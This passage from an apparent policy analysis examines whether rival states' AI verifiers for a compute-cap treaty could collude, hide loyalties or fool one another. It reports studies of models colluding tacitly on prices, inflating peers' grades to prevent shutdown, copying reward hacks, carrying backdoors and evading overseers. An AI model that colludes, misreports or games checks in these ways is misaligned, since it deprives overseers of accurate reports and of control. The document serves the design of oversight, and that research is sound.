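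Drexler later restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* as part of a larger framework in which AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans and humans choose between them. This framework is similar to a panel of verifiers that reports to states.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to Drexler in 2022. He thinks it is hubris to expect overseers to make twenty much smarter systems betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. The systems may find a way to cooperate that nobody anticipated.

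He also suggested how they might cooperate without exchanging messages. Each system imagines a range of systems it might be dealing with and works out how each would reason. It cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return. Sealed reports and restricted channels would be little protection, since the systems don't need to communicate.

The systems don't need similar goals to collude. Suppose A's and B's verifiers would each value control over the agreement at 10 points, and each expects 2 points from serving honestly until the states replace it. A plot that gives each an even chance of ending up in control is worth 5 points to each, so both gain by joining, although only one can win. They would have nothing to gain by colluding only if every benefit to one were an equal loss to the other. Yudkowsky conceded that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he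 thought that building such a pair would take far more control over AI goals than current training methods provide.

Another participant asked why AI systems with different goals would side with one another instead of with humans, suggesting that some might be partly on the human side and could form a coalition with people against the rest. Yudkowsky answered that this kind of cooperation depends on being able to predict the other party. He argued that the AI systems could predict one another well enough to rely on each other's cooperation, but people couldn't predict any of them. If people could, they could strike a deal with one system and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several.

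Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could do anything powerful enough to stop stronger and more dangerous systems from appearing soon afterwards. A treaty panel's verifiers have a more modest job. They have to read logs and estimate how much computing some chips did, and a system might do this well without being able to predict how a rival's verifier reasons. A, B and C might therefore be able to start with verifiers too weak to collude. But B could use its strongest models to disguise a breach, which would put pressure on the other states to use equally strong verifiers.

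### Does a verifier need lasting goals?

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI system must have aims of its own. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that want something and can wait for it. Drexler regards intelligence as a capacity for solving problems, which doesn't require such aims. He points to language models, which learn to predict text and can imitate a scheming character without wanting what the character wants. If a verifier is like that, it places no value on controlling the agreement, so the 10 points in the example above drop to zero.

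Drexler therefore thought that a claim that collusion is inevitable needed something like a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that a formal proof was unlikely. He agreed that non-colluding systems must be possible in principle, but doubted that people would find them in time with current training methods. He also worried that systems that spy on one another have to think about other minds and about deception. He would rather build a system that never considers these subjects and that sets off an alarm if it starts to. A verifier can't avoid them, because it has to look for deception.

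Wiping a verifier's memory after each inspection removes its knowledge of earlier favours, but not any goals that training produced. Such goals would be in the model's weights, which every fresh copy shares, so fifty copies that never communicate could all pursue the same aim. The states would have to look for such an aim in the model's behaviour, or avoid training methods that tend to produce one.

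They could also give the verifiers work that calls for less planning. Reporting how many chips are in a hall is one short task. Deciding over several weeks which logs to request and which staff to question requires a verifier to pursue an aim across many steps. Brokering requires even more planning, since the verifier has to steer both sides towards an outcome over months. If Drexler's argument holds for any of these systems, it holds most strongly for the one that reports facts and least for the broker.

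David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, takes a position between the two. He is convinced by Drexler's argument that people can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For two players without such constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach certainty as the systems become superintelligent. His example of the two-player case is *debate*, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A panel of three verifiers is close enough to that case to raise the same concern.

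Dalrymple also prefers to use AI where its cleverness affects only how fast a program finds an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Suppose B had to prove mathematically that its logged work stayed within the cap, and simple software checked each step of the proof. AI systems could search for the proof. If they all colluded, they could delay B's clearance by withholding a proof, but they couldn't get a false one past the software. This would work only for the parts of the agreement that the states can express mathematically, and only if the logs were complete.

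### One informer among two others, or nine

Suppose one verifier is considering a plot, and each of the others would independently expose it with probability 0.2. With two others, the chance that both stay silent is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With nine others, the chance that all stay silent is 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. Drexler prefers large numbers for this reason.

The chance that the other verifiers all stay silent about the plot depends on how many independent decisions they make. If they all reason alike, they either all expose it or all stay silent, and the chance of silence is 0.8 whether there are two of them or nine. If nine verifiers are built from three models, and copies of the same model always make the same choice, the chance is 0.51.

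The states can offer a reward for exposing a plot. Suppose the plot is worth 10 points to each verifier if everyone stays silent, and nothing if another verifier exposes it. A verifier that thinks the others will stay silent with probability 0.64 can expect 6.4 points from joining in, so the states would have to offer more than 6.4 points.

| The other verifiers | Chance that all stay silent | Reward needed to make exposure pay |
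|---|---|---|
| Two, deciding independently | 0.64 | more than 6.4 |
| Nine, deciding independently | 0.13 | more than 1.3 |
| Nine, built from three models | 0.51 | more than 5.1 |
| Any number, all reasoning alike | 0.80 | more than 8.0 |

The last row may be too optimistic. A verifier that knows it reasons like the others may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. It would then expect the others to stay silent if it does, so it would count on the full 10 points, and no smaller reward would tempt it to speak up. A participant in the 2022 discussion raised this problem about copies of a single model. Drexler agreed that people have to consider collusion between copies carefully and should, for some purposes, treat many copies as one source of information.

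A plot's chance of survival also depends on how the states respond to an accusation. If they ignore a lone accuser and act only when two verifiers expose the plot, it survives with probability 0.44 when there are nine other independent verifiers, instead of 0.13. With only two others, the probability is 0.96. This is another reason for a three-member panel to let a single alarm trigger a closer look.

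### Paying for exposure and separating monitors

Economists have studied similar problems with auditors, regulators and supervisors, who may take bribes from the people they are supposed to watch. Suppose B would gain 20 points from a secret breach, and the states pay a verifier's builder a reward for exposing one. With a single verifier, the reward has to exceed 20 points, because B could otherwise match it with a bribe and still not lose by the breach. With three verifiers, any of which could expose the breach, B has to bribe all three builders. A reward of 7 points is then enough, since matching it for all three would cost B 21 points.

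Rewards also give verifiers a reason to invent breaches, so the states should pay only when separate evidence, such as a test on B's chips, confirms the accusation. Some builders might not care about the reward. B's own government would be unlikely to give up a secret military advantage for a payment, so B might have to buy off only two verifiers, at 14 points, which it could afford. The states would then need a reward of more than 10 points.

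*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company with two kinds of auditor. The internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is more expensive but honest. Sending the external auditor at random can deter the internal auditor from colluding, provided that the penalty for a false report is large enough. If a verifier's builder would gain 5 points from a false report that goes unnoticed and lose 20 if the states discover it, rechecking a little over one case in five is enough. For A, B and C, human inspectors with their own instruments could serve as the external auditor. The states would have to be sure that these inspectors were honest, which the model assumes.

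In *Separation of Regulators Against Capture* (1999), Laffont and Martimort studied splitting a regulator's job in two. A regulator who knows everything about a firm can offer to hide a lot in return for a bribe. If two regulators each know only part and don't cooperate, each can hide less, and neither knows what the other has found. In the same way, the states could let one verifier read B's power meters and another read its network traffic. B would then find it harder to agree on a false story with either verifier. But the states would lose some of the duplication that catches honest mistakes, even if both verifiers still checked a random share of the readings.

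Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) addresses the problem of an unwatched supervisor. He proposes that the employer occasionally tell a worker in secret to slack off, and reward the supervisor for noticing. A supervisor who never looks, or who always reports good work, misses these rewards. The states could do the same by occasionally asking data centres in secret to break the cap, in runs that they would stop and erase afterwards. Each instruction would need a date and a cryptographic commitment made beforehand, so that B couldn't excuse a real breach by claiming that it had been instructed to break the cap.

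Rahman's method depends on the worker keeping secret which breaches are staged. If B tells a verifier, the verifier can report those breaches and ignore the real ones. Staged breaches are therefore a good test of a verifier's effort but a weaker test of whether it is colluding with B. None of these three papers is about AI, and all of them assume that monitors respond predictably to rewards and penalties. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its verification contract, but whether it holds for the AI system itself depends on what its training has taught it to pursue.

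### Copies that kept prices high

The best recent evidence of coordination without communication comes from a pricing game. In *Position* (2026), by researchers at Mila, IBM Research and Tara Research, two copies of a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 ran competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, the firms set prices for similar products that cost $1 each to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.93.

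The researchers told the copies to maximise profit and started them near the competitive price. The average price over 20 runs was $1.67. On a scale where 0 is the profit from competition and 1 is the profit from monopoly, the copies scored 0.44. They scored 0.61 when the instructions openly encouraged collusion, so they reached about 72% of that score without being told to collude.

Instructions not to collude lowered the firms' score to 0.19 but raised the average price customers paid to $1.90. The copies had become worse at making money without becoming more competitive. The same instructions worked better with a larger model, GPT-5.4.

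The researchers also added a third copy of the model as a warden that could fine the firms. The score was 0.39 with the warden and 0.44 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. This may be the paper's most relevant result for a panel of verifiers, since it suggests that a monitor built from the same model as the systems it watches may do little to stop them from coordinating.

*Position* calls the high prices tacit collusion, and the outcome fits the economic definition. But the copies may not have been cooperating, because other tendencies could have kept prices up. For example, they still charged about $1.32 for a product that cost $1 when the researchers told them to minimise the price. In any case, the game has nearly everything that Drexler says makes collusion easy: two players, the same model, many rounds and prices that both can see. The results support his list of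 dangerous conditions, but they don't show that three different verifiers with sealed reports would collude.

Copies can also act alike when it hurts them. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had 11 AI agents play the Minority Game, in which players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran the weaker Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage. When there were six Pro agents, they did worse than the five Flash-Lite agents, probably because the same reasoning led them to the same crowded choice. Cooperating copies would have split between the two options. This was a pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs of each setting, but it shows why similar behaviour isn't proof of collusion.

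### Models that protected other models

Verifiers on a panel may have to test one another, and the states could remove one that fails. Potter and colleagues studied a similar situation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They told a model about its past dealings with another AI system and gave it a routine task, such as grading that system's answers. Company policy was to shut down any system that scored below a threshold, and an accurate grade would have put the other system below it.

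Dawn Song and her colleagues tested eight models, and all of them acted to protect another AI system in some of the experiments, for example by raising its score. The rates varied widely, up to 99 per cent. Models did this more for systems that had cooperated with them before, but also for some that hadn't. Song told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other system (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

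*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and found the same general pattern, though its figures for one model differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system. They seem to have avoided harming someone they had worked with, and they showed no sign of special loyalty to other AI systems.

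These experiments don't show collusion as defined here. The protected system did nothing to get or return the favour, and had no information about it. But the states would still get a false report, and such leniency could make collusion easier. If A's and B's verifiers are lenient towards each other, each might come to expect it.

The highest rates may not apply to verifiers from rival states. According to the supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the two systems in the standard version of the experiment share a family name, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". They also have a history of 47 rounds of trust games. In the friendliest version, those games ended with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A's verifier would have no such history with B's unless the panel's own work created one.

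The study measured score inflation by comparing models that had information about the shutdown policy with models that didn't. This suggests that a verifier should not be told whose work it is grading or what will happen if the grade is low. Chemical weapons inspectors recode samples for a similar reason. Hiding the panel's rules from a verifier would be harder if the treaty were public and part of its training data.

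### Cheating that spread by imitation

In the largest recent study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined copying among AI agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the answer the faulty test expected, although the instructions forbade this. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running the same model.

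When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read a shared record of submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

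This is imitation, because the agents had no joint plan and gained nothing from one another's cheating. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat in the record. When the cheating agent also sent a chat message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. If the agents had been looking for partners, the message should have made some difference. Many seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and the record also contained a method that worked.

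A panel could have the same problem without any verifier intending to collude. Suppose C's verifier can read past reports and sees that the states accepted B's clean record even though B's verifier had skipped a difficult check. C's verifier might then skip that check next time. Rejecting the bad report would help only partly. When an AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. The states would do better to hide flawed reports from the verifiers.

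Honest warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the cheat was marked as accepted, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A dissenting verifier should therefore have a chance to object before the states accept a report.

Behavior also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. States could look for this behavior when choosing verifiers, though Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

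Vaid's results also give some support to starting each inspection with a fresh copy. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

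## Hidden loyalties and verifiers of unequal strength

Verifiers that never collude may still be unable to replace one another. If A has built by far the best verifier, and B's and C's miss many more breaches, the states can't safely dismiss A's. A also couldn't safely dismiss its own verifier if it suspected that the other two secretly favoured B. Premise 3 of the argument for several verifiers, that the others are good enough to replace any one of them, therefore depends on their loyalty as well as their strength.

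### Why rivals' systems might agree

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI might change society, discussed this problem in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Each side could train a model purely to make accurate predictions, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what it represents as true. If both sides do this well, their models should give the same answers, because both are predicting the same world.

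Shulman compares this to geology. Religions have incompatible creation stories, but scientists from all of them agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. People who can't follow the evidence can still see that scientists with different loyalties have reached the same conclusion.

Agreement between rivals' verifiers is credible for a similar reason. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that B's verifier clears B whatever it finds, and that it otherwise has the error rates used earlier. If it accuses B, the chance of a breach is 67 per cent, the same as after an alarm from a verifier that nobody suspected of bias, because a verifier loyal to B would never have raised the alarm. If it clears B, the chance of a breach is 3 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent when an unsuspected verifier clears B. Suspicion of bias weakens only the reports that favour the builder, so A should take B's verifier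 seriously when it accuses B.

Agreement is weaker evidence if both models learned the same mistakes from similar data. Training for accuracy also requires known outcomes, which the states would often lack. Shulman suggests developing rules of reasoning on questions with known answers, then applying them to questions without known answers. The rules should be few and simple, so that nobody can write the answers they want into them.

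He also suggests training an AI to get lies past the rules. Good rules would stop this AI but let an honest one through. Before the agreement started, A, B and C could pay a team to build a dishonest verifier and see whether the panel's reporting format exposed it.

### When one side is ahead

Shulman thinks the problem is relatively easy once AI is a mature technology and every state can train its own verifier from textbook knowledge. It is harder earlier, when one state or company has a large lead. A state that is behind can't assess the leader's model very well, and the leader may not want to hand it over, since the model provides much of the leader's bargaining power.

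Even handing the model over wouldn't rule out a *backdoor*, a hidden response to some special input. Shulman compares this to Windows. If Windows contained backdoors for the CIA, Russian or Chinese experts might find one, but they could not be sure of finding them all. An AI model can also behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase. If B's verifier had such a backdoor, B could put the phrase in a data centre's logs whenever it wanted a clean report.

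The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and retrain the model from scratch to check that they got the same model. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities into open-source software that anyone can read, and even a record of every change and every team meeting might not reveal one. Retraining would confirm that the model came from the declared data, but that data could still have caused a backdoor. Shulman does think records help, because a dishonest builder might make a mistake in any of them.

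### Cross-examining a stronger verifier

Shulman's partial remedy relies on arguments often being easier to check than to find. A state with a weaker model could use that model to question the leader's model, and accept only the claims its own model could confirm. The stronger model would have to follow rules such as stating its hypotheses before seeing the data, running experiments on camera and giving consistent answers. Shulman doesn't expect this to be as good as a model that both sides trust, but thinks it might make up the difference on some critical questions.

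This would probably work better for accusations than for clean reports. If A's verifier reports that B trained a model during the eleven days of missing logs, it can point to particular chips and a rise in power use, which C's weaker verifier can check. If A's verifier reports that A's own data centre is clean, it can't point to any single piece of evidence, and C would have to repeat most of the inspection. Yet if A is the leader, the other states most need help with inspecting A's data centres.

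In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who did difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable AI model did much better than either the model alone or people without help. This early evidence was encouraging, but the model was only prone to errors, whereas a rival's verifier might be trying to mislead.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models in four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. It measured strength in Elo points, from a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. From the results, the paper estimated how often an overseer would succeed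 against a model rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one impostor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate is the closest of these to cross-examination, and its result is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. But the judges could rely only on what the debaters said, while C's verifier could check the logs. The estimates are also extrapolated from lines fitted to the game results. The figure for Backdoor Code looks especially pessimistic, because in the actual games even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers.

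The results suggest that the type of task matters as well as the size of the gap. Stronger judges did better in debates, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at disguising it. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from added intelligence. For the panel, this might mean asking a stronger verifier to support each finding with a measurement that a weaker one can repeat.

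The estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time will all succeed only 51 per cent of the time. C could try this with A's older models, which A might be more willing to share than its latest. But C would have to trust each model before using it to check the next, and A could have put the same backdoor in all of them.

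Later theoretical work gives debate some mathematical guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites proofs of this kind, including an analysis of when debate still works despite *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments containing a mistake that even an honest opponent can't locate. Designers can learn from such proofs what conditions a debate would have to meet, but not how often C's verifier would catch a lie by A's.

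### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A verifier has a *hidden loyalty* if someone has made it tend to favour one party while appearing neutral. The other states will expect A's verifier to lean towards A and can allow for that. A loyalty to B inside C's verifier would be more dangerous. Under majority rule, B would have two of the three votes, and the panel could never find against B.

A model may come to favour someone without anybody planning it. The post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* cites the example of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended.

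States are also unusually well placed to insert a loyalty deliberately. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), they have very high technical ability and few budget constraints, and if caught they risk diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions. An employee caught doing the same would risk prosecution.

Talking to a model is a poor way to find such a loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger gave models of three sizes a loyalty to one politician that appeared only in certain conversations. In those conversations, the models showed it about 70 per cent of the time. Auditors tried five ways of drawing it out, and none worked unless they knew who the politician was. When they did know, they succeeded 0 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the model.

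The panel's auditors would at least have a short list of parties a verifier might be loyal to. They could give a verifier the same logs three times, labelled as A's, B's and C's, and see whether its verdict changed. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison by substituting other politicians, which helped confirm whom the model favoured only when the auditors also knew what activated the loyalty. Swapping the labels would expose a verifier that always favoured B, but not one that favoured B only when a secret phrase appeared in the logs.

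*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22 per cent. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since the states could hardly dismiss a verifier because of a list of ten suspicions. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

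Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model that had not been given a hidden objective falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. A could therefore get a confession from B's verifier even if that verifier had no hidden loyalty.

The more promising methods need more than conversation.

- *Reading the training data.* Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples from training sets in which a known share of the examples taught the loyalty. When the share was one in eight, five of the seven samples that got the highest rating for suspicion were such examples. When it was about one in 32, one of three was. Other researchers have found ways to pass on a trait through data that look harmless, which this method might miss.
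- *Comparing internal activity.* The method in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) looks for internal features that a set of reference models lacks. It found planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in all six runs. But the researchers used conversations in which the model was already pursuing the objective, and the states might not have any.
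- *Questioning a copy.* Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a second model on the answers of a model with a secret. Under the most direct questioning, the originals confessed 22 per cent of the time on average, and the copies 65 per cent at their most talkative. Most of this gain disappeared when the copy started from a different base model, so A would probably need the base model of B's verifier as well as its answers.
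- *Teaching the behaviour.* Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster, and the auditors didn't need to know what triggered it.

The last method would suit a treaty panel well. The states could train three copies of a verifier, one to favour each of A, B and C, and see whether the verifier learned one loyalty much more easily than the others. Kane and colleagues distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from an ordinary one, but the model that favoured Russia was not among them. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

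These results come mostly from behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results can vary a lot with how the model was trained and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A government hiding a loyalty would presumably also try harder than researchers building a test case. For now, the states could use these methods to find reasons for suspicion, but a clean result would not be good evidence that a rival's verifier had no hidden loyalty.

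The tests could also be compromised. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI systems from several vendors and get evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated. B should therefore not supply the software that tests B's verifier.

### How good a substitute has to be

C might have no strong model of its own to build a substitute for A's verifier from. It could start from an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, but if that model came from A or B, it might contain a rival's backdoor.

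In the earlier example, the states needed three years to replace their only verifier. A ready-made model could save some of that time, but turning it into a verifier, installing instruments and persuading rivals to accept it might still take years.

If the states required every verifier to use open weights, they could examine one another's verifiers with methods that need access to the model. But B could download the verifiers and practise fooling them. The states also couldn't use any stronger models that their companies kept private, so the verifiers might miss more breaches.

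Whether a weaker verifier is good enough depends on how much a secret lead is worth. Suppose A's verifier catches 92 per cent of breaches and C's catches 85 per cent. If a secret lead is worth 4 points, either verifier is far better than the states need. If the lead is worth 20 points, cheating earns an average of 2.5 points under A's verifier and 3.9 under C's, while keeping the cap earns 3. C's verifier would then fail to deter cheating, although it catches only slightly fewer breaches than A's.

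Two weaker verifiers together might replace the stronger one. If B's verifier also catches 85 per cent and the correlation between their misses is 0.26, the two catch about 94 per cent when an alarm from either is enough. They would raise more false alarms, and they can replace the stronger verifier only if B's verifier is honest about B. The states could therefore have a good substitute for A's verifier when they inspect C's data centres but a poor one when they inspect B's.

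### One verifier that everyone builds

The states could deal with unequal verifiers more directly by building one together. A, B and C would pool their engineers, inspect one another's work and run the finished system in a data centre that they guard jointly. Every state would then have an equally good verifier, and the weakest state would gain the most. The panel of three honest verifiers described earlier failed to agree in 14 per cent of clean cases, whereas a joint verifier would give one verdict based on one reading of the agreement. B would have to show its secrets to one system instead of three, and the states would need only one team of engineers, who are scarce.

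Joint construction could also make backdoors harder to insert, because the other states can watch the engineers at work, which they can't do when B builds its own verifier. Shulman thinks it's important that people each side trusts help create, train or audit such models. For AI systems powerful enough to enforce rules, he wants intense joint auditing and, ideally, approval of the systems' motives by a large supermajority.

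Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a small precedent in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack adds that one verification system could check compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements, which would make complying cheaper.

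The states can inspect every byte of ordinary code and prove that it does its job. They can't do this with an AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Joint inspection would therefore be less reliable for the model, which makes the judgements, than for the software around it. The states could train the model together on data that all of them had read, but the data might still give it a hidden loyalty.

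They would also have to agree on hardware. Recent Nvidia chips support *confidential computing*, which keeps data secret while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but notes that it wasn't designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power. Even after decades of arms control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are very hard to detect, so B would have little reason to trust one made by A or A's allies.

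The states could each supply a computer, run the same verifier on all three, and compare the results. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so engineers would have to make the arithmetic match exactly. The comparison would expose a tampered computer but not a backdoor in the model, because all three computers would run the same model.

A joint verifier would also make the states dependent on a single system again. If they came to distrust it, they would have no substitute ready, and in the ten-year example they would again tolerate up to 0.6 points of harm a year rather than 0.1.

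Separate verifiers don't always protect the states better against hidden loyalties than a joint one, though. They do much better when one alarm is enough to start an investigation than when a majority must agree. Suppose B has a 5 per cent chance of secretly corrupting any verifier that it doesn't build alone, and that its attempts succeed or fail independently. It then has a 5 per cent chance of controlling a joint verifier. With three separate verifiers and majority rule, B already controls its own and needs only one of the other two, so its chance of being able to block every finding is 9.75 per cent. If one alarm is enough, B has to corrupt both of the others, and its chance falls to 0.25 per cent.

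The states could use different methods for different parts of the system. They could jointly build the ordinary software that reads meters, checks signatures and compares records, since every state can inspect it, and separately build the AI systems that judge compliance. They could also jointly build a modest AI verifier from a model whose weights are already public, and keep it running as a spare. No state would have to reveal its best model, and if A's verifier had to be withdrawn, A would not have to rely on B's and C's alone.

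## Who chooses, pays and rotates the verifiers

Even loyal and capable verifiers can make a poor panel if B decides which of them serve. Premise 4 of the argument for several verifiers is that no party or verifier controls who serves. B could gain that control by hiring or paying the verifiers, deciding who may enter its data centres, or choosing the successor when one leaves.

### Choosing among honest verifiers

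If B chooses the verifier, it can get a false clean report without corrupting anyone. B's chips would reach the cap of 4 × 10²⁵ operations by running at about 46.3 per cent of their full rate for 100 days. Suppose they ran at 48 per cent, and that honest verifiers' estimates scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A verifier drawn at random would put the rate below 46.3 per cent, and so clear B, about one time in five. If B knows how each candidate would read its meters, it needs only one whose estimate would fall below that threshold. Similarly, if A chooses the verifier and B's chips ran at a lawful 44 per cent, A could look for a candidate that would wrongly report a breach.

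| Candidates | B broke the cap and chooses: chance of a clean report | B kept the cap and A chooses: chance of an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| One, or one drawn by lot | 20% | 13% |
| Three | 48% | 33% |
| Ten | 89% | 74% |

More competition makes the result worse here, because the chooser has more estimates to pick from. The figures are for candidates whose errors are independent. If the candidates all made the same mistakes, B would gain less from choosing among them.

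Builders who want the contract will also learn what the chooser likes. A computer maker that buys chips from two suppliers wants good chips, so the suppliers compete to make them. A state under inspection wants a clean report, so builders who depend on it for work will compete to be lenient. They would compete to be harsh if state A hired them to inspect state B. Builders have less reason to be too lenient or too harsh if the states hire them jointly, before anyone knows whose data centres each builder will inspect.

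### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Plants in the study reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, would have cost around 40,000. Because the fees were so low, some auditors probably never took the pollution readings.

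*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 plants at random, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

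Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Auditors at the treated plants were 80 per cent less likely to do this. These plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at the same time. The difference remained within these firms, which were more truthful at plants that hadn't hired them, so choosing auditors of good character would not have been enough.

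Gujarat already had a rotation rule that limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. False reports were common anyway. The plant still chose the next auditor, and a firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to find another.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without assignment by lot, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

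The larger difficulty for states A, B and C is that they have no regulator above them, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. B could stop paying into the central fund when a verifier accused it, so the states should deposit several years' fees in advance.

### What happened when a third rating agency grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's long dominated this business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

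Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to examine how the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, responded. Where Fitch gained more business, their ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

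S&P and Moody's rated almost every bond that Fitch did, so companies weren't simply replacing a strict agency with a lenient one. Becker and Milbourn's main explanation is that an agency gives up easy money today to protect its reputation and future business, and has less reason to do so if a competitor will take part of that business anyway. Defaults can also take years to expose a bad rating. A secret breach of the computing cap might never come to light, so reputation would probably restrain verifiers even less than it restrains rating agencies.

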